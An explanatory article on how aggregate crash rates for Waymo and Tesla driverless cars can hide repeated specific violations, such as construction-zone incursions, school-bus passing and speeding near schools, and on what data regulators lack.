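As of November 2026, Waymo's cars had a low rate of injury crashes but kept repeating a specific error. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's DMV cited "recurrent incursions" into construction zones when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo has answered earlier criticism by citing its 95% and 82% crash reductions. The DMV's finding and Waymo's figures can both be accurate, because that autumn's closed-lane entries caused no collisions and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

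Crash totals also need to be adjusted for miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

A general crash rate reveals little about one type of violation. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles in a year, has 134 injury crashes and illegally passes 100 school buses. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, those passes add 0.1 injury crashes to the expected total. (The number of passes and the risk are invented.) Even 1,000 passes would add only one expected crash, which nobody could distinguish from chance variation in a total of 134. The crash rate would also not reveal whether a patch had eliminated the error.

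Tesla's record may contain a similar pattern. TecnoAndroid reports that NHTSA is examining complaints that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. None of these episodes involved a collision or injury, so the company's count of zero would not include them.

In their June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. The federal order requires none of these unless a crash occurs. Even with these data, NHTSA would need counts of encounters with stopped buses to judge a school-bus patch.
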